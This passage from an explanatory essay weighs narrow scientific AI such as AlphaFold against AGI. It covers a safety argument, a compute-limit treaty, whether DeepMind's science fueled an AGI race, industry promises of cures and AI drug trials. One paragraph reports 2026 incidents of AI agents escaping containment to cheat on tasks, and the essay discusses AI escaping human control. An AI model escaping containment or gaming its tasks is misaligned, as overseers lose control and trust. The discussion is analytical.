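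A full-scale Scientist AI would belong in the third row, but nobody has built one. AlphaFold has all three properties when a laboratory can test its prediction, so people with very different ideas about safety can all cite it as an example. But they cannot tell from its success which of the properties a safe system needs.

### The safety argument

The case for science without AGI can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

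1. An AI system can escape human control only if it combines broad intelligence, goals and enough ability to act. (Empirical)
2. Nobody yet knows how to make a system with all three do reliably what people intend. (Empirical)
3. Developers can build useful science systems that lack at least one of the three, and can keep them that way. (Empirical)
4. Those systems can deliver most of the scientific benefit that people expect from AGI. (Empirical)
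5. People should not risk a catastrophe for benefits that they can mostly get without it. (A value judgement)

Conclusion: developers should build those science systems and not build AGI, at least until somebody learns how to control it.

There is a good deal of evidence that control remains unsolved. For example, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks. It is much harder to show that a disaster requires all three of broad intelligence, goals and the ability to act, since no AI has yet escaped human control permanently. The argument also covers only AI that escapes control. A person who wants to cause harm can supply the goals and the actions, and may need only a narrow system for the rest.

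AlphaFold shows that a science system can be useful without goals or general knowledge. It is also easier to keep that way than Scientist AI. Bengio and his colleagues admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. They propose using a second copy to block dangerous questions and answers, but say that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

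How much science people would lose without AGI is the most uncertain part of the argument. Bengio and his colleagues suggest that narrow systems might be enough "for now", because most research stays within one field. If Hassabis is right that the biggest advances will come from combining fields, giving up AGI would mean losing much more science, and the judgement about risk would be harder to make.

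### Who decides what counts as narrow?

Even if the argument is right, a ban on AGI that spares narrow systems would require someone to decide which systems are narrow. AlphaFold is easy to classify, but a model trained on proteins, chemistry and the whole medical literature is not, and its developer would have a strong incentive to call it narrow.

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed answer. Their draft treaty does not define "narrow". It regulates computation instead, by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model:

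- Up to 10²² operations, developers need no approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do this much in around a week.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must submit all their code and data, use only techniques on an approved list and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much.

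An international technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and anything else its director considered safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception. So the director and two rival governments would decide which large science systems people could build. Medical researchers could apply under a named category, while physicists with a large model for fusion would have to persuade the director that it was safe.

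Computation is a poor measure of generality because a large narrow model can use more of it than a small general one. Scher and his colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

The limits would also weaken with time. The researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and would no longer need approval. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better general algorithms, and the technical body could lower the limits. An AI system that only designed such algorithms would be narrow, but the treaty would probably forbid it.

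Scher and his colleagues reply that a limit can be useful without being exact. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a number left them less to argue about than a description would have. The researchers would set the limits low and make exceptions, because they think blocking a harmless medical model would delay some treatments, while allowing one superintelligence could kill everyone. They accept that their plan would sacrifice some benefits and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

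This answer is reasonable for small models and obvious cases such as self-driving cars. It is less convincing for large models that combine several sciences, the ones Hassabis expects most from. The officials would have to judge those models one by one, with little idea in advance of what each could do.

Scientist AI would be one of the hardest cases. A full-scale version would almost certainly exceed the limit, and it would use a new training method not on the approved list. Bengio thinks it would be safe because it would have no goals, but counting operations cannot show whether a model has goals. A law against agents would suit his proposal better, but inspectors would then have to monitor how people used a model after training, since a user can add goals later. The treaty Bengio outlined to Wiblin would instead commit countries to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not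 use it to dominate others, without ruling out AGI.

A treaty also could not undo the release of existing models. Scher and his colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. The draft would limit further training of those models but could not stop people from using them. The researchers therefore want an agreement before anybody trains a model that is dangerous simply to run. After that, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it, and inspections would have to be much more intrusive.

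## The charge that celebrated science served as cover and recruitment for an AGI race

Supporters of narrow systems admire AlphaFold because it did something useful without AGI. A more critical view is that AlphaFold and DeepMind's other famous results made AGI easier to pursue by winning over people who might have objected and attracting people who wanted to help. This charge has three versions, each of which needs different evidence.

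| Version | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cover | DeepMind's leaders chose prestigious projects in order to disarm critics | Documents or testimony from the time, or a decision that makes sense only as publicity |
| Cover in effect | The projects shielded DeepMind and Google from scrutiny, whatever anyone intended | Signs that journalists, officials or the public went easier on the company's general AI because of its science |
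| Fuel for the race | The projects drew in talent, money and rivals, and so helped to start the AGI race | Researchers, investors or rivals who say the science moved them, and events in the right order |

Celebrated science cannot easily both provide cover for an AGI programme and speed up the race. It works as cover only if people see it as separate from AGI or harmless, but it makes rivals hurry only if they see it as progress towards AGI. Both could still happen if the public saw AlphaFold as medicine while competitors saw it as a sign of what DeepMind might build next.

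### Who makes the charge

Nobody seems to have published the whole charge in one place. *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay from the Genuine Intelligence Project of the American Association of University Professors' North Carolina branch, comes closest to claiming that celebrated science served, in effect, as cover. It describes AlphaFold as the most influential public demonstration of AI's supposed powers, and criticizes people for taking it as proof of what "essentially-unrelated" AI products could do. It also says publicity about AlphaFold is a large part of why people defend AI by saying that it may harm the environment but at least it cures diseases. The essay calls Hassabis a crank but does not accuse him of planning any of this. Its claims about public opinion rest only on the author's impression.

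The linguist Emily Bender makes a related point about the whole field in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article (Bender, 2026). She argues that grouping protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots under one name is "part of the marketing pitch", because it suggests that one flexible technology does everything. She traces the habit to the 1950s, when researchers invented the term "artificial intelligence" for a grant proposal, so her criticism is not specific to DeepMind. Her objection applies well to AlphaFold, whose accuracy does not show that a chatbot's answers are reliable, but less well to Gemini, which does handle many unrelated tasks.

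Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, discussed *Supremacy*, her book about the development of AI, on the podcast Keen On America shortly after the 2024 Nobel Prizes. She made the most direct criticism of the prize itself in *Nobel prizes give Google the glow it craves* (2024), a column reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. She called the award a "reputational boon" for Google and Hassabis, and warned that it could obscure concerns about AI and the few companies that control it. But she did not think the science was a disguise. In her account, Hassabis founded DeepMind with idealistic goals such as curing cancer, which faded after the sale to Google and especially after the release of ChatGPT.

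The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, accuses OpenAI of choosing a noble mission to attract people. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she says Altman could not match Google's money or head start, so he made OpenAI a non-profit with a compelling mission to "recruit talent, recruit public goodwill". She does not make this charge about AlphaFold. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she praises it as a specialised tool that needed relatively few chips, and says this is the type of AI people should be building.

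Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres also prefer limited systems. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their paper on how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They connect the goal to eugenics through transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology, and end by urging researchers to build "well-defined and well-scoped systems", according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They attribute the pursuit of AGI to ideology, an explanation that doesn't depend on AlphaFold.

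In September 2025 two protesters, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office. In *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on the company's managers, directors and employees to do everything they could to stop the race to more powerful general AI. He wanted DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Trazzi ended his strike after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, while Sheremet planned to continue. The protesters' demand for a conditional halt was close to the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis later said might become necessary.

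Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, as well as on his rivals and an estranged co-founder, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). A blog review, also titled *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes a man who wants to use AGI as a physicist uses a particle accelerator, to find out what reality is. If this portrait is accurate, Hassabis wants AGI for the sake of science, which would count heavily against the charge that he planned the science as cover. His motive would not settle how his projects affected public opinion or his competitors.

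### Did DeepMind choose its projects to disarm critics?

Hassabis wanted recognition. According to The Star's column, he told staff for years that he wanted DeepMind to win three to five Nobel Prizes within a decade. Protein structure had a clear test of success, which let the company "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves", as Moult told Scientific American. A film crew was also in the room in 2021 when the team discussed how to release AlphaFold, though Hassabis told Abram, in the interview Versolexis transcribed, that the cameras very rarely followed the team and happened to be there that day.

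All of this shows that DeepMind wanted people to see its work. University scientists also want prizes and attention, and few people would call their research a cover for something else. The protein work was planned as cover only if somebody at DeepMind expected objections to AGI and picked proteins to weaken them.

The project's history makes that step look unlikely. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis recalled that he had been interested in protein folding since he was a student at Cambridge, where a friend talked about it obsessively. He also said most people thought it would take at least ten to twenty years for the data and algorithms to be good enough. A company that mainly wanted good publicity had little reason to pick a problem it would probably fail to solve and enter a blind contest with public results.

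But only about two dozen people were running the protein project when it succeeded in 2020, or 1.6% of a workforce that Olson puts at roughly 1,500. Its failure would therefore have done little damage to the rest of DeepMind's work. The small share also suggests that DeepMind was not mainly a biology laboratory, although it leaves out people who worked on other scientific problems.

The *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of emails that became public mostly through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, contains examples of evidence for planned messaging. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In January 2016 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the lab could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". In 2018 another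 co-founder, Greg Brockman, called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

No similar emails from DeepMind's leaders about AlphaFold have come to light. Their absence counts less in DeepMind's favour because no lawsuit has made its early discussions public, as Musk's did with OpenAI's. Even so, the accusation is about what particular people intended, and nobody has produced a document or a witness to support it.

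### Did the prestige reduce scrutiny?

It is easier to show that DeepMind's reputation improved. According to a profile in UnHerd, people considered the company's plan to build AGI outlandish when it started in 2010, but a series of breakthroughs and the sale to Google gradually reduced their scepticism. AlphaFold 2 "stunned the scientific world" in 2020, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for chemistry* (2024). The biologist Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, said it would change medicine, research, bioengineering and "everything". Hassabis received a knighthood as well as the Nobel, though UnHerd points out that he is still much less famous than Jeff Bezos or Bill Gates. If AlphaFold shields Google from public anger, it does so even though most people don't know who led the work.

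Olson expected the Nobel to help Google, which was facing antitrust cases. She thought two prizes connected to its scientists would make it easier to argue that its services were good for society (Geoffrey Hinton, who used to work there, had won a share of the physics prize). She also expected the prize to give Hassabis more credibility within Alphabet, where he was leading the effort to catch up with OpenAI, and perhaps a smoother path to the top job. These predictions are sensible, but she made them within days of the award, when nobody could know whether any regulator or customer would treat Google differently.

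Nobody has clearly shown that the prestige of celebrated science reduced scrutiny of AGI development. Researchers could test this by telling only half the people in a survey about AlphaFold, then asking everyone how strictly governments should regulate models like Gemini. If the people told about AlphaFold favored much looser regulation, that would be good evidence that the science works as cover, whether or not anyone intended it to. Historians could also compare how officials treated Google and its less celebrated rivals when they released similar models.

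Olson, a critic, also used the prize to remind readers that Google gets almost 80% of its revenue from advertising, that it had fired two leading AI ethics experts, and that Gemini often made mistakes. The hunger strike took place eleven months after the award. Hao judges chatbots against AlphaFold and finds them lacking. DeepMind's fame did not protect it from these critics, but they were already paying close attention to AI. Someone who reads only one news story about AI in a year, about a Nobel Prize for medicine-related research, may well come away with a kinder view of the industry.

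### Giving AlphaFold away

DeepMind's decision to publish AlphaFold's predictions for free probably did more for its reputation than anything except the Nobel. Hassabis said at Stanford that the structures would have been hugely valuable as a private asset, possibly worth billions of dollars. He said DeepMind released them because it could have followed up only a tiny part of the research they made possible, and because it had trained AlphaFold on public data that structural biologists had spent decades collecting, so it seemed right to give something back.

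Accounts differ on how Google took this decision. Hassabis said its executives loved science and "totally got that", and called it "an easy discussion". Two months later, Scientific American wrote that the decision had reportedly caused friction inside Google, because AlphaFold brought prestige but little direct revenue. Hassabis was there, but he had good reason to be polite about his colleagues. The magazine was relaying other people's reporting and did not say who had objected or when. Both accounts could be true if the executives who approved the release were happy with it and others resented it later, when Google was under pressure from ChatGPT.

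If there was friction, it counts against the idea that Google as a whole saw AlphaFold as a way to win goodwill, since some people there evidently thought goodwill was not enough in return. Easy agreement is more ambiguous, because the executives may have loved the science, seen that a free gift to biology would make Google look good, or quite possibly both.

Google gave biologists a great deal but also kept a way to profit from drugs. Alphabet owns Isomorphic Labs, which raised $600 million in its first round of outside funding. DeepMind released the trained AlphaFold 3 model in 2024 for academic research. Companies often support science this way, and it does not require any hidden connection to AGI.

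### What drew researchers to DeepMind

The best-known recruit is John Jumper, who has a doctorate in theoretical chemistry from the University of Chicago. Announcing his move to Anthropic in 2026, he wrote that Hassabis "took a real chance" by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after he finished that doctorate, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Universities rarely give so much responsibility to someone so new, so an ambitious scientist could reasonably prefer DeepMind. But Jumper was thanking Hassabis for the opportunity, not explaining why he had joined.

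DeepMind was also well funded. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who was leading AI work at Musk's company Tesla, told him that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, excluding computing. He guessed that they had since reached $500 million a year. He did not separate salaries from other costs. Alphabet's net income in 2016 was about $20 billion, so it could pay DeepMind's expenses for that year with little more than 1% of its profit.

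An email Brockman sent in February 2016 includes a few individual pay figures. DeepMind had offered John Schulman, who joined OpenAI instead, a total of $250,000 a year. Facebook had verbally offered another of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million, and Google was paying Ian Goodfellow $765,000, mostly in stock. If DeepMind generally paid less than its rivals, its researchers must have valued something else about it, and the scientific mission is an obvious candidate. But this is only one offer from DeepMind, and the three researchers may have differed in seniority or in what they could get elsewhere.

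It is also hard to separate the attraction of science from the attraction of AGI. Some researchers wanted to work on proteins, others wanted to build a general intelligence, and DeepMind offered both. OpenAI recruited excellent people in 2015, when it had no scientific results, so a laboratory did not need a success like AlphaFold to hire for AGI. The recruitment charge would be much stronger if several former employees said that they had come for the science and that DeepMind had then moved them to general-purpose models. Jumper's case does not quite fit that description, because he was still working on AlphaFold years after he arrived.

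### What OpenAI's founders wrote about DeepMind

There is far more evidence that DeepMind helped to start the race. In May 2015, more than a year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI and thought it could attract many of the fifty best researchers.

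Concern about Google affected how the founders presented OpenAI and the salaries they offered. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce a billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). As a non-profit, OpenAI received about $135 million in donations. On launch day, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI a huge counteroffer the next day, and that its people had been "literally cornering" researchers at a conference. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore any counteroffers.

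Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and told Brockman that OpenAI had to hire the best people or DeepMind would beat it. In an email that week, which OpenAI later published, he estimated that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. The estimate turned out to be far too high, but it helps explain his urgency.

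The founders kept comparing themselves with Hassabis after that. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship" and did not want Musk to be able to create one either. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, wrote in February 2018 that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. In an undated note, Altman wrote of "race dynamics vs Demis + brain [probably Google Brain] + whatever, gotta get there first".

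These emails also mention DeepMind's results, but those results are in games. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that AlphaGo had helped confirm OpenAI's approach, in which AI systems learn by competing against one another. That December, Musk linked to a newspaper article about AlphaZero's success at chess and wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering compared with DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors, because it expected to need many billions for computers and staff. AlphaZero was only one influence on that decision, since Musk had left the board by then and OpenAI's own progress in games was also making its staff think AGI might come sooner.

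Microsoft, which became OpenAI's main backer, was also watching DeepMind around 2015. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2025 that it did so because deep neural networks were showing real promise in areas such as translation, and Microsoft wanted to see how it could take part. He was recalling events from a decade earlier, and he described Google's AI work as a whole.

OpenAI launched about three months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and DeepMind did not start on AlphaFold until after that match, so neither AlphaGo's victory nor AlphaFold can have caused OpenAI's founding. DeepMind already had an openly declared plan to build AGI, a concentration of talented researchers, early success with Atari video games, and Google's money, which were enough to alarm Altman and Musk.

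OpenAI might have existed even without DeepMind. Altman thought somebody would build AGI regardless. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page, then his friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Google Brain was also a powerful laboratory. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that it had about 100,000 graphics chips, while DeepMind had to rent 5,000 from it for AlphaGo. Altman, Musk and the others also chose to respond to their fear by entering the race. But DeepMind probably made a substantial difference to how quickly they moved, because they mentioned it and Hassabis so often over so many years.

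### An aim that DeepMind never hid

DeepMind's main defence is that it was always open about trying to build AGI. In 2010, its founders pitched investors on the idea. Hassabis told The Verge that Google's agreement to buy the company provided for DeepMind to pursue general AI. In 2022, DeepMind still described AGI as its long-term aim, in a statement quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper critical of how people talk about AGI. Hassabis could easily have talked only about proteins in his Nobel lecture, but near the start he showed a slide saying that DeepMind began "as a research lab to build AGI", with games as a stepping stone.

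This is a good answer to the claim that DeepMind used science to conceal its purpose, but a weaker one to the claim that science served as cover in effect, because goodwill can make people less critical of a plan they know all about. A few weeks after the prize announcement, Hassabis and Manyika (2024), in *AI will help us understand very fabric of reality*, presented AI as a tool for answering the great unanswered questions of science and described DeepMind's mission as building AGI responsibly. A reader who admired AlphaFold might accept the whole argument without noticing that AlphaFold is not AGI and carries few of its risks. However, Hassabis and Manyika made the argument openly, and anyone could disagree with it.

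The other defence is that AlphaFold is useful to biologists whatever DeepMind's motives were. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project summarises some of its effects, as measured by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein. Research on proteins whose structures nobody had determined rose by 23% to 32% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Structural biologists now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%. About 12% of researchers who use one common experimental method start from an AlphaFold prediction.

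These are solid benefits for a field that already worked well, but they are smaller than the publicity suggested. Only 6% of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey usually or always trusted such predictions enough to skip an experiment. Hill and Stein also found no statistically significant rise in relevant medical patents between 2019 and 2025, though drugs take so long to develop that this could still change. AlphaFold's reputation so far exceeds its medical results, and this gap is the main support for the claim that it served, in effect, as cover. If people credit AI with cures that do not yet exist, they may accept more risk from AGI.

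Of the three versions of the charge, only the claim that celebrated science fueled the race has strong documentary support, and that support has little to do with AlphaFold. DeepMind's pursuit of AGI, its hiring and its backing from Google frightened the people who founded OpenAI, and its success at games later gave them more reason to hurry. DeepMind presented those games as steps towards AGI, so they were never a cover for it. AlphaFold may have made the public more comfortable with the race, but OpenAI had already been competing with DeepMind for five years when AlphaFold had its major success in 2020.

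## The industry's promise of faster science

DeepMind's closest rivals, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, also promise that general AI will transform science. Both say AI could help cure diseases that doctors have been unable to cure for generations. Some of the industry's supporters conclude that slowing AI down would kill patients who need treatments that only general AI could find in time.

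### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biophysicist, made the best-known version of the promise in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked what would happen once AI was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and developers could run millions of copies of it. He calls this "powerful AI", and it is close to what Hassabis means by AGI. He predicted that it would let biology make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. According to McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

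Amodei estimates that a few widely useful tools, such as CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines, drive more than half of progress in biology. *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a page of extracts from his essay with a reader's comments, includes his argument that skill probably matters more than luck in these discoveries, because very few researchers make them and often the same people make several. If skill is scarce, machines that supply much more of it should produce more discoveries. This is plausible, but a researcher who succeeds once also gets more money and better students, which would make a second success more likely even without unusual skill.

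The AI he has in mind is a virtual biologist that does not just analyse data but also designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them, and invents new methods. His forecast therefore depends on a general agent, and more systems like AlphaFold would not be enough to fulfil it.

Amodei was "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time. He now wants developers to slow down, so he evidently thinks some delay is acceptable.

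### Programmes for science

OpenAI hopes to speed up science partly by automating AI research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he admitted it might fail. An automated AI researcher would help build better AI, which could then speed up other sciences. The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to prevent such a system.

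In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Science, a commercial application that brings together the databases and software that scientists use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), a general agent coordinates the work and can use more than 60 specialised skills and connections to other tools. The application records how it made each output so that scientists can check and repeat the work. Mackenzie reported in *Early verdicts on Claude Science* that early users liked many of its features but thought its reasoning needed work. In interviews described in Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026), 79% of scientists named trust and reliability as the main barrier to using AI.

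The US government has its own programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start in November 2025. His order called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department will connect its supercomputers to federal scientific data, train scientific models and build AI agents to test hypotheses. It hopes to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Amodei's forecast implies a larger speedup, with biology alone moving about ten times faster.

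### From cures to power stations

The promise of cures also helps companies ask for money, electricity and freedom from regulation. In January 2025 Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Altman said people would be amazed at how quickly AI would help cure cancers and heart disease. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described AI that would design a personal cancer vaccine, which robots could make in about 48 hours. Trump said he would use emergency declarations to help the companies get enough electricity. But in its written announcement, OpenAI stressed American leadership, jobs and economic growth, and did not reserve any of the computing for medicine.

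Six months later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which began by promising that AI would help Americans discover materials and make new drugs. It then said that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and called for rapid construction of data centres and power supplies.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowdown in AI would cost lives, and that preventing AI that could have saved people was "a form of murder". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the new investors when Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug company, raised $5 billion in November 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said the money would help move its first drug programmes towards clinical trials. The company had already raised $2.1 billion in May, and the two rounds were the largest investments in biotechnology that year, according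 to Jensen's *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026). Most of this money supports models that simulate biology, so scientific AI can attract billions of dollars without being AGI.

The public likes the promise but does not seem to accept light regulation in return. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026) reports that 48% put curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, making it the most common choice. But 71% wanted regulation, and only 15% trusted AI companies to police themselves.

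### What a year's delay would cost

Andreessen's argument is easier to judge with numbers. The ones below are illustrative, since nobody knows how many deaths AGI would prevent.

About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would cost 6 million lives. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a risk of human extinction of about 0.07% would cost the same number of lives on average:

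6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07%

A year's delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.07 percentage points. If it lowered the chance from 5% to 4.9%, it would save more lives than it lost.

If narrow systems could prevent half of the same deaths, the death toll from a one-year delay in AGI would fall to 3 million, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.04 percentage points. The table applies the same arithmetic to longer delays, including the ten and twenty years that Hassabis has mentioned for his preferred path.

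| Length of delay | Share of deaths AGI would prevent | Share of that benefit narrow systems provide anyway | Lives lost to the delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | None | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 1 year | 10% | Half | 3 million | 0.04 points |
| 1 year | 50% | None | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 10 years | 10% | None | 60 million | 0.73 points |
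| 10 years | 10% | Half | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 20 years | 10% | Half | 60 million | 0.73 points |

These break-even points are low compared with the risks many AI researchers discuss. Under the table's first assumptions, removing the 1% risk Bengio called unacceptable would justify a delay of almost 14 years.

The calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and anyone who gives those lives much weight will accept a far longer delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The calculation also counts all deaths equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill people of all ages. Counting years of life lost instead of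 deaths would usually lower the break-even point.

Other omitted factors would strengthen the case for speed. AGI might also relieve pain, disability and poverty, and help to stop other catastrophes, such as pandemics. If it could end ageing, it might eventually prevent far more than a tenth of deaths. But even if AGI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk from AGI by about 0.73 percentage points.

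The hardest number to estimate is how much a delay would lower the risk. A year that researchers spent learning to control AI might lower it a lot, but the risk could rise if one company stopped and a more careless one took the lead. The benefit from narrow systems affects the result less than the estimate of risk does, because even a generous assumption about that benefit only halves the harm from delay, while people's estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

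### Drugs in trials

Patients have not yet received much of the promised benefit. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table shows three of the most advanced candidates and Isomorphic's programmes.

| Candidate | Condition | Stage | What AI contributed | Next step |
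|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA review | Machine learning and physics simulation helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA decision, early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 | Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule | Main results, about October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase 3 | AI helped to optimise an antibody | Main results, late 2028 or early 2029 |
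| Isomorphic Labs' own programmes | Cancer and immune disorders | Before human trials | AI models help to design the molecules | First trials |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval and clearly works. In two large trials, about 70% of psoriasis patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. Chu reported in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* that it also beat Sotyktu, an existing drug of the same type. But Nimbus, which discovered the drug, worked on a target scientists already knew, and the company's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

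Rentosertib can more fairly be called an AI drug, but the medical evidence for it is weaker. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks among those on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres among those on a placebo. The new trial will follow about 320 patients for a year. Many promising drugs fail at this stage. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, 33% of those get through Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder get through Phase 3, so only 6% or 7% pass all three. Two earlier AI candidates have dropped out, one in Phase 1 and the other in Phase 2.

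Isomorphic is behind the schedule Hassabis hoped for. In January 2025 he said he expected drugs designed with AI to be in trials by the end of that year. In November 2026 the company was still reporting positive results only from preclinical work, "setting the stage for clinical entry". By then it had raised $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). A delay of a year or two is ordinary in drug development, but it is a reason to discount predictions about how soon AI will cure diseases.

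These drugs are weak evidence of what AGI could do, since nobody has built it, but they show how much work remains after a computer suggests a good molecule.

### Laboratories and clinical trials

If finding good ideas is only a small part of medical research, a machine that is very good at finding them will not make the whole process much faster. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and then six years of trials and review. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 6.4. Patients would get the drug about a third sooner, a real benefit but far less than a tenfold speedup.

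Laboratory work is hard to speed up. McCarty points out that inserting a piece of DNA into cells, a step in most molecular biology experiments, can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Making DNA became about 200 times cheaper between 2000 and 2020, but the price has not fallen since. Sometimes nobody knows why an experiment fails. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its results. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily residue without being told to look for it.

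Biologists also lack the data to train the models they want. McCarty notes that hundreds of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, the best-studied microbe, still have unknown functions. When scientists deleted one important gene from mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. He thinks cheaper DNA, faster-growing bacteria and better measurements would speed up biology and supply data for better AI. Many of these improvements do not need AGI.

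Amodei agrees that data, slow experiments and the complexity of living things are obstacles. He thinks they would limit AI at first, but that it would gradually find ways around them, for example by inventing better experiments. He also thinks many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and small effects take a long time and many patients to detect. A drug that worked very well would need a shorter trial. The first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 received emergency authorisation 11 months after the virus's genome was published.

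The vaccine example is impressive but unusual, because governments paid for factories in advance and the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon knew whether the vaccines worked. Zasocitinib is probably a better guide to ordinary drug development. Its effect is large and obvious, yet Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 and the FDA will not decide whether to approve it until mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA's review will take only about six months of those seven years. Most of the time went on testing whether the drug was safe and effective, so lighter regulation of AI would have done almost nothing to bring it to patients sooner.

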